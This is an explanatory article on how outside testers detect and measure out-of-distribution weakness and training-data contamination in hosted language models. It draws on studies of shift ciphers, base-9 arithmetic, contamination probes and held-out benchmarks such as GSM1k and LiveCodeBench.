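# Detecting out-of-distribution weakness in language models tested only through an API

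## What does it mean for a prompt to be out of distribution for a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts the text that comes next. Most of the leading models are hosted, which means the company that trained the model keeps it on its own servers and customers reach it through an application programming interface (API). The API lets a program send the model a prompt and receive a reply. People use these models to write software, answer medical questions and read contracts, and some of their prompts are unlike the text the model learned from. Outsiders who want to know whether a model does worse on such prompts have to test it through the API.

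A request to an API names a model and contains the prompt, often with standing instructions before the user's text. It also includes a few settings, such as a limit on the reply's length and a number that controls how randomly the model chooses words. The API returns the generated text, the reason generation stopped, and a count of tokens, which are the words or pieces of words the model reads and writes. Some APIs also return log-probabilities, the scores the model gave to possible next tokens, but many no longer do.

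A tester with black-box access to a model can send inputs and read outputs, but cannot see the weights (the learned numbers inside the network), the activations (the values the network computes while processing a prompt) or the training data. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 with only this access, and had no information about the models' size, architecture or pretraining.

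### How training sets what is familiar

Language models are trained in stages, and each stage makes different things familiar to the model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Embers of autoregression* that understanding a model's strengths and limits requires considering this task. The model gets far more practice with what is common in the text than with what is rare.

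Developers then train the model further. In supervised fine-tuning, they show it prompts with good replies. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own replies, and training makes those that pass a check or that people prefer more likely. These later stages teach the model to follow instructions and reason at length, but they can also narrow the range of its replies. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* that fine-tuning data usually contain only one or a few worked solutions per problem, so the model learns to favour those methods. Its first answer is right more often, but the chance that at least one of many attempts is right can be lower than before.

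The same effect appeared in two small open models, of about half a billion and one billion parameters, that had to find a path through a branching graph. When the training solutions took the correct branch without giving a reason, the models became highly confident in their choice of branch, whether it was right or wrong. When the solutions worked backwards from the goal, which left no branch to choose, performance over repeated attempts stayed close to perfect. A problem on a familiar subject can therefore still require a method that later training has made the model less likely to use.

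*Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines an input as out of distribution (OOD) with respect to a given training stage if it is unlikely under that stage's data. The paper's example is a coding instruction in an odd format, which may be ordinary in the pretraining text but unusual in the fine-tuning data. If the model fails on it, the problem is in following the instruction rather than in knowledge of programming, so the remedy is different.

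### Distribution shift and its kinds

A distribution describes which inputs and answers turn up, and how often. Write x for the input, here a prompt, and y for the correct answer. Their joint distribution splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x)

*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard definition, which says that a distribution shift occurs when the joint distribution of prompts and correct answers in the test differs from the one in training. The joint distribution is the product of P(x), which is how often each prompt occurs, and P(y|x), which is the correct answer given the prompt, or the spread of correct answers if there are several. A change in either factor can cause a shift.

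A change in P(x) alone is a covariate shift. Spelling mistakes are an example because they make a question look unusual without changing its answer. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) added single-character typos to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, and sent them to two small OpenAI models through the API. With typos in 5% of the words, the accuracy of GPT-4o mini fell from 82.10% to 74.85%, and that of GPT-5-thinking-nano, with no limit on its reasoning, fell from 91.26% to 86.45%. Suresh and colleagues didn't test larger OpenAI models, for which the drop may be smaller.

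When P(y|x) changes, the same input has a different correct answer. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a taxonomy of generalisation tests, gives the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review. The taxonomy calls this label shift, while *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) calls it semantic or concept shift.

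For language models, the boundary between a change in the input and a change in the answer depends on what the prompt states. Once the prompt mentions that the product is mascara, x itself is different, so the change in the answer becomes a change in the input. This helps testers because a model can handle a change in inputs without retraining, but it can't be expected to handle a changed rule it has no information about.

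The shifts that matter most for language models are these:

- Later events: a user asks who won yesterday's election, which no training text describes.
- Rare subjects or languages: a question about tenancy law arrives in Faroese instead of English.
- Unusual formats: a programming task comes as a table of numbered fragments instead of a paragraph.
- Changed rules: Wu and colleagues asked models to run programs in an invented version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0.
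- Longer or newly combined steps: the task is to multiply twenty-digit numbers, or, in an example from Wang and colleagues, a clinician asks about a new drug in a new group of patients.

### Whether the term still applies

The classical definition suits a model that learned one task from one known dataset, where a researcher can compare the training data with the test data. *LUNA* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023) argues that this fails for large language models because their training data are often inaccessible or too large to explore, and because the models perform so many tasks that a measure of shift designed for a single task does not fit.

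Researchers have often assumed that test and training data differ without verifying it. The 2022 taxonomy puts such studies in a separate category, "assumed shift". BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, falls into this category because the training data of the models it tested were not public. Access to the weights does not settle the question either. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) studied the open models OPT and OLMo2 and tried two methods of detecting whether the supposedly OOD test sets had appeared in their pretraining data. The results were inconclusive in most cases, although the models did not seem to have memorised the sets outright.

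One view is that "out of distribution" has lost its meaning for language models. If the training set is most of the web, almost anything a tester can think of may be in it, so a good score on an "OOD" test may show only that the model has seen the material. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of protective measures, calls defining OOD inputs for a language model "generally very difficult, if not impossible". Image models have a similar problem. Recent ones score near the ceiling on older robustness tests, but *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) notes that nobody can tell whether they generalise better or were trained on the same distortions. Yu and colleagues describe avoiding the problem by discarding the pretrained weights and training every model from scratch on known data, but this is expensive for a laboratory and impossible for a customer of an API.

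Yet research on images also provides the best counterargument. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) sorted a web-scale image collection by style, so that a model could be trained only on natural images and tested on drawings and other renditions, or the reverse. Models again struggled with unfamiliar styles. Web-scale training had hidden this difficulty by including the test styles, but had not taught models to handle styles they had never seen. Li and colleagues designed six new distortions to be unfamiliar even to models with web-scale training. The versions of Gemini and GPT-4o tested had significant trouble with these distortions, while the best models in the comparison matched or beat the best human observers.

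Unfamiliar inputs still exist, but someone has to specify what they are. The 2024 survey on safeguards concedes that OOD inputs are easier to define once the setting is specific. Wu and colleagues add that unfamiliarity comes in degrees. The models they tested in 2023 did better at addition in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. The concept is also worth keeping for a practical reason. Rogers and Luccioni (2023) observe in *Position* that models in use keep receiving inputs with new topics, changing language and questions whose correct answers have changed.

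This second view is more useful for testing. When the training data is secret, nobody can check an unqualified claim that a prompt is out of distribution. But testers can look for evidence on a narrower claim, such as that base-9 sums are much rarer on the web than base-10 sums, even if the exact ratio is unknown. "Out of distribution" is therefore best read as "unlike the training data in a stated respect and to a stated degree", where the degree is usually an estimate.

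### OOD weakness and the matched control

An unfamiliar input is not yet a weakness, since the model may handle it perfectly well. An OOD weakness is a fall in performance on unfamiliar inputs compared with familiar inputs of equal difficulty:

OOD gap = accuracy on the familiar version − accuracy on the unfamiliar version

Without the familiar version of a task as a matched control, a low score on the unusual version could simply mean that the task is hard. Unfamiliarity and difficulty can vary separately. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that making tasks easier did not necessarily improve the results of the leading models of mid-2025.

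*The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) uses an unusually tight control to test models on questions about databases. It keeps each question's wording and path of reasoning the same and changes only the values in the database, so that they contradict what the model may remember. GPT-5.4-Mini was equally accurate on the original and changed databases when it only had to look up a single cell. Its accuracy fell by 10.13 points on moderately complex questions and by 18.92 on those that required combining several rows or reasoning over time. Stronger models scored higher but still did worse on the changed databases. The comparison is useful only if accuracy on the original databases is high enough to leave room for a drop. It was 5.14% before instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, and 68.22% afterward.

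Addition in base 9 shows how much a control has to rule out. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8 and carries at nine instead of ten. The 2024 version of *Reasoning or Reciting?* gives the example 27 + 62, which is 89 in base 10 and 100 in base 9. Seven and two make nine, so you write 0 and carry 1, and then two, six and the carried one make nine again. Suppose a model gets 98 out of 100 such sums right in base 10 and 70 in base 9. Unfamiliarity is only one possible explanation for the 28-point drop.

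The base-9 sums may simply be harder. Their results have more digits on average, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. The model may also convert the numbers to decimal, add them and convert the total back, with a chance of error at each conversion. *Learning Representations for Reasoning* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to do this when asked to reason step by step without worked examples. For 27 + 62 in base 9, this means converting the numbers to 25 and 56 in decimal, adding them to get 81, and converting 81 back to 100 in base 9. A tester can remove part of the difference in difficulty by choosing a base-10 sum with the same carries. In base 10, 38 + 62 also carries twice and comes to 100, so it is a fairer control than 27 + 62. The extra conversions are harder to match, and perhaps the tester should not try. Wu and colleagues suggest, when discussing melodies moved to another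 key, that a model's reliance on such a two-step method may itself be a sign that it has learned the usual version too narrowly.

Another possibility is that the model answered a different question. If the prompt does not mention the base, 89 is correct. If the prompt mentions the base but the model misreads it, the model has made a real error, but in reading the instruction rather than in adding. Wu and colleagues test for this with a comprehension check, a much simpler question under the same rule. For example, a tester might ask which number follows 28 in base 9. The answer is 30, and a model that replies 29 is still counting in base 10.

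Finally, the base-10 score of 98 may be too high because of contamination, which is the presence of test questions or answers, or close copies, in a model's training data. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and the web may well contain most of their base-10 sums. The model could then have recalled some answers instead of computing them, and the gap between the base-10 and base-9 scores would overstate how much its skill at adding depends on the base. Longer numbers make a better baseline because most of their sums have never appeared anywhere. Contamination can also raise the base-9 score, since base-9 addition does appear online, though rarely. Wu and colleagues accept that the gap could be larger for a rule that was completely absent from the training data.

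These pairs take care to construct, though simple ones are easy to produce in bulk. The arithmetic questions in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) pair each base-10 calculation with one in another base, such as 14 + 57 = 73 in base 8.

### Why standard detectors do not carry over

Machine learning already has detectors for unfamiliar inputs. They score how typical each input is and flag those that score below a threshold. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) compared four of them on LLaMA models of 7 to 65 billion parameters, with access to the models' weights. Two of the detectors use the scores the model gives to the possible answers. The other two measure how far a new text's embedding, the list of numbers by which the network represents it, lies from the embeddings of familiar texts.

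The two embedding methods worked far better than the simplest method based on answer scores, which uses the model's highest probability for any answer. With sentences from film reviews as the familiar set and text from quite different datasets as the unfamiliar one, both embedding methods scored at least 0.99, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. The answer-score method scored between 0.78 and 0.94, and only 0.44 to 0.62 when newsgroup posts were the familiar set. A tester with black-box access could use at best the weaker method, and only if the API returns log-probabilities, because the embedding methods need the model's internal representations.

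In these experiments, "familiar" meant belonging to a dataset that the researchers had picked. A detector of this kind can recognise that a sentence is not a film review, but it cannot determine whether LLaMA was pretrained on similar sentences.

Suresh and colleagues came closer to measuring how familiar a prompt is to the model itself. They used a second network to break down the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, into separate concepts, and found that more concepts became active as they added typos. For the two OpenAI models, they could measure only the fall in accuracy because the API gave no access to the models' internals.

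## How can a tester tell what is unfamiliar to a model whose training data are secret?

Outsiders cannot look up what a hosted model was trained on, so they estimate it from the date of a text, how often similar text appears in public, and whether an open training corpus contains it. A tester can also invent a task, or search the model's replies for traces of the material. Each of these proxies for familiarity depends on an assumption that can be wrong.

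### Material from after the training cutoff

Text written after training ended cannot be in the training data, so a text's date is the simplest proxy for whether it is unfamiliar to the model. To use this proxy, the tester must know the training cutoff, the date after which the data contain little or nothing. Companies often declare a cutoff, but it can be far from both the date the model gives when asked and the date at which its knowledge ends.

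Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, looked for the date at which a model's knowledge runs out. They selected 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025, scored each model's answers from 0 to 2, and used a statistical procedure to find when the average score fell. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the score fell in September 2023. OpenAI had declared a cutoff of July 2024, and the model's own answer was September 2021. Claude Sonnet 4's score fell slightly in February 2023 and steeply in December 2024, so its training data may cover the months in between only thinly.

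Refusals make the measurement harder to interpret, because developers may train a model to decline questions about events after a declared date even if its pretraining data contained the answers. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95% of the questions after the second fall.

One model can also have several cutoffs. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and Weller (2024) probed models with successive versions of the same sources and found that the effective cutoff varied by source and was often far from the reported one. They traced this to old text in new web crawls and to flawed removal of duplicates.

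The date at which a model's scores fall is too early to use as a cutoff for unfamiliar material, because the training data may include some later text. Material published after the model's release is safer, but a company can change a model behind an API without changing its name, so even this material may be in the training data.

A recent test may still contain old content, since this year's exam may reuse a problem from ten years ago. Recent material may also cover different subjects, use different words or contain harder questions than older material. If a model scores 80% on questions from 2024 and 70% on questions from 2026, a tester cannot tell from the dates alone how much of the drop comes from unfamiliarity.

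### Counts of public material

Counting how often a task appears in public text lets a tester estimate how unfamiliar it is to a model, which a date alone does not. In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues made such counts and compared them with the accuracy of the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The main example was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". Decoding takes the same steps for all 25 possible shifts, but people use some far more than others. Members of online forums hide spoilers with a shift of 13, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and a shift of 1 is the natural choice for explaining the idea. These three are the most common in C4, a large open collection of web text.

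McCoy and colleagues told the models which shift the cipher used and showed them one worked example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of 100 ordinary sentences correctly at a shift of 1, 76% at a shift of 3 and 51% at a shift of 13. At every other shift it scored below 3%. Difficulty can hardly explain why GPT-4 decoded most sentences at shifts of 1 and 3 but almost none at a shift of 2.

Sorting tasks gave a useful check. GPT-4 did much worse on the rarer order when the counts were far apart, and about equally well when they were close:

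| More common task | Less common task | Ratio of counts in C4 | GPT-4 on the more common task | GPT-4 on the less common task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 13 | Decode a shift of 2 | about 60 to 1 | 51% | 2% |
| Sort words alphabetically | Sort words in reverse | about 150 to 1 | 80% | 32% |
| Sort numbers in descending order | Sort numbers in ascending order | about 1.5 to 1 | 80% | 82% |

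The correct answer can be unfamiliar too, even when the task is common. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) · P(output)

In a cipher, only one sentence could have produced the coded message, so the first factor on the right is zero for every other sentence. The second factor, how probable the sentence is in general, should therefore not matter. But a model estimates the first factor imperfectly, which leaves several sentences possible, and the model tends to choose the most natural-sounding one. GPT-4 decoded "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users" as "Sorry, Annabeth writes to our Prophetic Users". With the shift fixed at 13, its accuracy fell from 51% on ordinary sentences to 13% on sentences of scrambled, unlikely words. A tester who considers only how common the tasks or prompts are will miss failures caused by an improbable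 correct answer.

Testers who rely on counts from a public corpus assume that it resembles the secret one. The cipher results give reason to doubt this, since a shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, yet GPT-4 did better at shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that its training data may have held a different mix of forum posts and explanatory articles. Counting mentions of a task can also miss cases where people do it without naming it, as they often do when they list numbers in ascending order. Testers also count public code repositories to judge how rare a programming language is, and those counts have similar limits.

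### Does familiarity still predict accuracy?

The gaps found in 2023 shrank quickly once developers trained models to reason at length. In the follow-up paper *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave some of the same tasks to the September 2024 version of o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, with default settings. It scored about as well on the rare versions of the tasks as on the common ones. For example, it formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%.

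These scores were too close to the maximum to show a gap, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was substantially better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. When the sentences encoded with a shift cipher were improbable, it decoded a shift of 13 better than a shift of 12. Accuracy had also still depended on the answer's probability, ranging on the shift cipher from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

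The follow-up also measured token use, which a tester can see through an API because OpenAI reports how many tokens o1's reasoning used, though it hides the reasoning itself. On ciphers and acronyms, o1-preview used far more tokens for the rare version than for the common one, even though its accuracy was nearly the same. On the other three pairs of tasks, the token counts were similar. Higher token use can therefore reveal extra difficulty that does not show up in accuracy, but token use does not always rise on the rare version.

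Later results on the cipher are higher still. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) averaged accuracy over all 25 shifts and asked models to reason step by step. GPT-4o scored 79.5%, and o3-mini scored between 93.6% and 98.4%, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do. The items were easier than in 2023, because each was a single seven-letter string from the most probable group. These results show that rare shifts are no longer a barrier in themselves, but they don't show how well the models would do on improbable answers.

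Writing out the steps seems to account for part of the improvement. In an example from *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o correctly decoded a message with a shift of 6 after writing out every letter, but made a mistake when it encoded a message without writing out the steps.

By late 2026, the best models rarely failed simple tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduced 544 new elementary prompts, and the top five models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single attempt. The prompts came in groups of four close variants. When a model had to answer all four correctly on four attempts each, the average for the same five models fell to 85.8%. The exam does not compare rare tasks with common ones, so the remaining errors, most of them in reading images, provide little evidence about unfamiliarity. But the scores suggest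 that testers will need harder tasks or repeated attempts to detect an effect of rarity in current models.

### Searches of open training corpora

A few developers publish their training data, and a tester can search these corpora for the test material. If the search finds nothing, the material may also be unfamiliar to the model being tested. This inference assumes that different developers train on much the same text, which is plausible for the public web but not for data they license or generate. It also assumes that the search would find the material if it were there.

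Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, tested the second assumption on Olmo 3, a model with open data. They looked for semantic duplicates, which are training items that pose the same problem as a test item in different words or supply its solution. They used embeddings to find the training texts closest in meaning to each test item, then had another language model judge whether the pairs matched. The search covered all the data from the later training stages but only 1% of the pretraining data.

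One study found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a set from the programming contest site CodeForces. The usual filters, which look for shared strings of text, missed almost all of these. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and less than 1% of those for MBPP. The closest match was a duplicate for only 28.4% of CodeForces problems, and the study reached 76% by checking the top 100 matches in each training dataset.

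Material can become familiar to a model even if the training data contain no duplicate of it. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned models on data in which 4 items in 10,000 were rewritten versions of problems from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points on other MuSR problems that the models had not seen in any form. In related experiments, most gains did not carry over to similar benchmarks. A model can thus become used to the style of a test, which a search for individual questions would not reveal.

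Testers with fewer resources can search the web instead of a corpus. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) searched for 513 MMLU questions. They flagged the 13.8% for which the top five results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. The true share on the web is probably higher, because the search returned only short extracts from a few pages. However, Reddy M and Karmakar note that a question's presence on the web does not prove that a model memorised it.

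A model is also more likely to be familiar with text that was repeated often in its training data. In *Memory Dial*, Zhang and Emami (2026) trained families of open models under increasing pressure to memorise and found that frequent sequences were easier to memorise than rare ones. One copy of a question in an obscure archive is therefore weaker evidence of familiarity than a thousand copies on revision sites.

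### Tasks invented for the test

If public text covers too much for a tester to find an unfamiliar task, the tester can invent one. McCoy and colleagues invented Boar Etruscan, a variant of the children's code Pig Latin. Both move the opening consonants of each word to the end, but Pig Latin then adds "-ay" and Boar Etruscan adds "-uv". In 2023, GPT-4 correctly converted 39% of sentences into Pig Latin but only 13% into Boar Etruscan. The two tasks are equally complex, so the comparison largely controls for difficulty. Once a paper describes an invented task, however, later models may train on the description, and the task may no longer be unfamiliar to them.

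Programs can generate an unlimited number of new test problems. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* generates its problems from templates with adjustable difficulty and averages accuracy over 20 random problems at each setting. A new problem may still belong to a familiar type of task, such as long addition with new numbers.

An invented task can also have the same structure as a familiar one. A puzzle about assigning wizards to towers may be the same problem as a textbook exercise about assigning workers to shifts, and a model that detects the shared structure can reuse a method it has already learned. The tester should therefore state what is new about the task, whether that is the numbers, the wording, the rule or the method of solution.

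### Looking for traces in the model's replies

Contamination tests use the model itself as evidence. The simplest asks it to complete a test item:

1. Take an item and cut it partway through.
2. Send the first part to the model and ask it to continue.
3. Compare the continuation with the original text.

A long exact match on distinctive wording is strong evidence that the model saw the item, but the lack of a match is weak evidence that it didn't, because models learn from far more text than they can reproduce word for word. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a version of the completion test that supplied 50 tokens and measured how far the model's output matched the next 50. It used 11 open models with public training data, so it was known which datasets the models had seen. The test's AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen seen dataset scores higher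 than a randomly chosen unseen one, was 0.732, compared with 0.5 for guessing. High scores went mainly to repetitive material such as computer code.

For multiple-choice tests, the tester can hide an answer option instead. Reddy M and Karmakar masked one wrong option in each of their 513 questions, told the model which option was correct, and asked for the exact wording of the hidden one. In a second test, they hid a long word in the question. GPT-4o reproduced 15.6% of the hidden options exactly and 62.1% of the hidden words. Across six models, Reddy M and Karmakar flagged an average of 72.5% of the questions as memorised.

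That figure is probably much too high. Reddy M and Karmakar compared the models with random guessing, but a good reader can often fill in a missing word without having seen the sentence before. Wrong options can also be predictable. If the visible choices are 10, 20 and 40, then 30 is a sensible guess. Newly written questions of the same kind would be a better baseline. The results for DeepSeek-R1 are also odd, because it reproduced no option or word exactly but had the highest rate of partial matches. In a related test, it answered only 29.2% of ordinary MMLU questions correctly. A fault in collecting or scoring its replies seems at least as likely an explanation as an unusual form of memorization.

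Another test changes an item slightly and looks for a sharp fall in performance, on the theory that a model that has memorised an answer will often fail on the altered item. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) applied this test to eight open code models. Performance fell unexpectedly little on CVEFixes and Defects4J, two benchmarks that researchers widely suspect of having leaked into training data. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models may have generalised, but the models could also have been trained on many versions of the same problems. A large fall is ambiguous too, since the researchers acknowledge that it can result from a gap in knowledge instead of memorisation.

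### How "Uncovering the Tells" works

Lau and colleagues designed their own method to detect exposure without requiring the model to recite anything. It measures whether extra context helps or hurts the prediction of the next token:

1. Choose a document from the dataset and a position in it.
2. Give the model the true text up to that position and record whether it produces the correct next token.
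3. Repeat the request with extracts from three similar documents in the same dataset placed in front.
4. Compare the two results.

For each position j, the change is

δ_j = (1 if correct with context, otherwise 0) − (1 if correct without context, otherwise 0)

It is +1 if the context helped, −1 if it hurt and 0 if it made no difference. The contamination score is the share of harmful changes among all changes:

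S = n₋ / (n₊ + n₋)

Here n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positions where context helped and hurt. Extracts from similar documents should supply useful vocabulary and style when the text is new, but they should add little when the model has already learned the text, and can interfere with recall. In one patent from the training data of Pythia-410M, a small open model, context helped at 2 positions and hurt at 11, which gives a score of 0.85. In a patent from 2025, it helped at 10 and hurt at 1, for a score of 0.09.

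Only about 10% of positions change, so testing just those would give the same precision with about a tenth of the queries. Nobody knows in advance which positions will change, so the method gives priority to those where the preceding words also occur in the added extracts. Sixteen tokens per document were enough, and testing more brought little improvement. With 100 documents and two requests per token, an audit of one dataset takes at most 3,200 calls.

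On the 11 open models, with 125 million to 14 billion parameters, the method reached an AUC of 0.952 for whole datasets and 0.780 for single documents. It is thus much better at detecting whether a model was trained on a collection than whether it was trained on a particular question.

The unseen datasets in this comparison were newer than the models' training data, so the problem with dates applies here too. Lau and colleagues measured how well content alone could distinguish the seen datasets from the unseen ones by training a simple text classifier, without using any language model. It reached an AUC of 0.718, so the two groups differed in content as well as exposure.

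They then controlled exposure by fine-tuning Pythia-410M on either GSM8K (school mathematics problems) or MBPP, two datasets that the text classifier could separate perfectly. Before fine-tuning, both datasets scored below 0.1. After training on GSM8K alone, GSM8K scored 0.53 and MBPP 0.07. After training on MBPP alone, GSM8K scored 0.07 and MBPP 0.64. The scores therefore depended on exposure. In a larger experiment that assigned datasets to training at random, the AUC was 0.858, which may be a fairer guide than 0.952, although the models and datasets were different.

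A text classifier would be a useful check on any comparison of questions from before and after a cutoff. If the classifier can easily tell the old questions from the new ones, a fall in the model's score may reflect the change in content.

### Failure on commercial models

The method requires the model to continue a document, but chat models normally reply to it. To avoid this, Lau and colleagues used prefill, an API feature that lets the tester write the start of the model's reply, which the model then continues. In their tests on open models, the correct token was the top prediction at 72.6% of positions with prefill and at 1.6% when the text was sent as an ordinary user message.

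Prefill did not solve the problem for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. About 93% of their replies without added context were still in the voice of an assistant, and the correct token appeared at only about 1% of positions. Some scores were also based on very little data. For example, Opus 4.5 had the maximum score of 1.00 on a set of mathematics problems because of three changes in a single document. Lau and colleagues do not treat the Claude results as evidence of contamination.

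Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did continue the text, but datasets they had probably seen scored close to material from 2026. DeepSeek-V3, for example, scored 0.42 on Wikipedia and 0.48 on Reddit posts from 2026. This is partly because strong models predict ordinary text well with or without help, which leaves few changes to count. Some providers have also withdrawn prefill from their newer models, so a tester may be unable to run the method on them.

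### Why a negative result does not show that material is new

MMLU scored at or below the 2026 material on all five commercial models. The method more likely failed to detect exposure to MMLU than showed that the models had never seen it, since MMLU is one of the most widely copied tests on the web.

Other negative results are open to the same doubt. A model may have learned from a text without being able to recite it, or from a paraphrase that a search for the exact wording would miss. Later training can also make a model less likely to reproduce what it saw. Before relying on a negative result, a tester should try the same method on text that the model has almost certainly seen, such as old and popular Wikipedia articles. If the method doesn't detect this text, its failure to detect the test material isn't evidence that the model never saw it.

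A positive control shows only that the method can work on that kind of text. Stronger evidence of novelty has to come from knowing who wrote the material, when, what they based it on and who has seen it since. Novelty is harder to establish for benchmarks assembled from material already online, such as the software repair tasks in SWE-bench.

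## How are held-out test sets built, and how long do they stay held out?

A held-out test set consists of questions that neither the model nor its developer has seen before the test. Testers build these sets in two main ways. They can write new questions to match an established public test, which serves as the familiar control, or they can keep adding questions and score each model only on those that appeared after its training cutoff. Neither kind is likely to stay held out for long, because testing a hosted model normally means sending the questions to the company that trains it.

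### New questions matched to an old test

By mid-2024 the best models scored above 95% on GSM8K, OpenAI's public set of school mathematics problems from 2021, and many researchers suspected that models had trained on its questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They compared models' scores on GSM8K and GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the same style. People wrote the new problems without help from language models, at a cost of about $180,000.

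The comparison depends on the new problems being as hard as the old ones. Zhang and colleagues matched them in four steps:

1. They estimated the difficulty of each GSM8K problem by counting the calculations in its solution.
2. They showed each writer three GSM8K problems of a given length and asked for an original problem with the same number of steps. The mix of lengths they requested followed GSM8K's.
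3. A second person solved each new problem without seeing the answer, and a problem stayed in only if the two answers agreed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this check and 1,375 also passed a final quality audit.
4. They discarded more problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K, since models make more mistakes with large numbers.

Human annotators then checked how closely GSM1k matched GSM8K. Nineteen tried to pick out the one new problem in groups of five and succeeded 21.83% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Fourteen others solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new set may be slightly easier. Another check used GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data are older than GSM8K, and each did about equally well on both sets. The GPT-2 result is weak evidence, because the model solved fewer than 1% of the problems in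 either set and its score could hardly have been lower on GSM1k.

Zhang and colleagues ran the main tests between April and July 2024, with five worked examples from GSM8K in each prompt and default settings for the models behind APIs. Some small open models dropped by up to 8 points, while the leading models hardly changed:

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
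| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | +0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |

The leading developers may have cleaned their data more carefully, or their models may be able to solve new problems whether or not they have seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only model in its family whose score didn't drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model.

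The size of a drop also depended on the prompt. With different worked examples and a different answer format, the drop for Llama 3 8B Instruct shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL did slightly better on the new problems than on GSM8K under the first prompt, but 6.4 points worse under the second. The second prompt also raised its GSM8K score from 18.7% to 76.0%. The scoring program rejected correct answers that were in the wrong format, so scores under the first prompt probably reflected formatting more than arithmetic.

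Leaked questions explain only part of the drops. Zhang and colleagues used log-probabilities to measure how much probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K, and found a rank correlation of 0.36 with the size of the drop. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but did not assign the text an especially high probability. Its training may have conveyed the correct reasoning without including the questions themselves. Developers may also have gathered similar problems for training, or released whichever version of a model scored best on GSM8K.

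A matched test set detects familiarity with particular questions, but not with the type of question. GSM1k, for example, imitates GSM8K so closely that a model drilled on thousands of similar word problems would do well on both.

GSM1k was in active use for less than a year. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish it in June 2025, or earlier if three open models of different origins reached 95%. Its leaderboard, Scale AI's *Math*, is labelled "Deprecated (as of January 2025)". The questions are now public as Scale AI's *gsm1k* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, so newer models may have trained on them.

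### Questions that keep arriving

LiveCodeBench, which Naman Jain and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces its questions over time rather than keeping them secret. It collects problems from the programming contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and CodeForces and labels each with its release date. Testers can then score a model only on problems released after its training cutoff.

Publication dates can also reveal leakage. Jain and colleagues found that a DeepSeek coding model scored much lower on LeetCode problems published from September 2023 onwards, and that GPT-4o did so on problems from November 2023 onwards. Each drop began near that model's training cutoff, which suggests that the models had seen some of the older problems.

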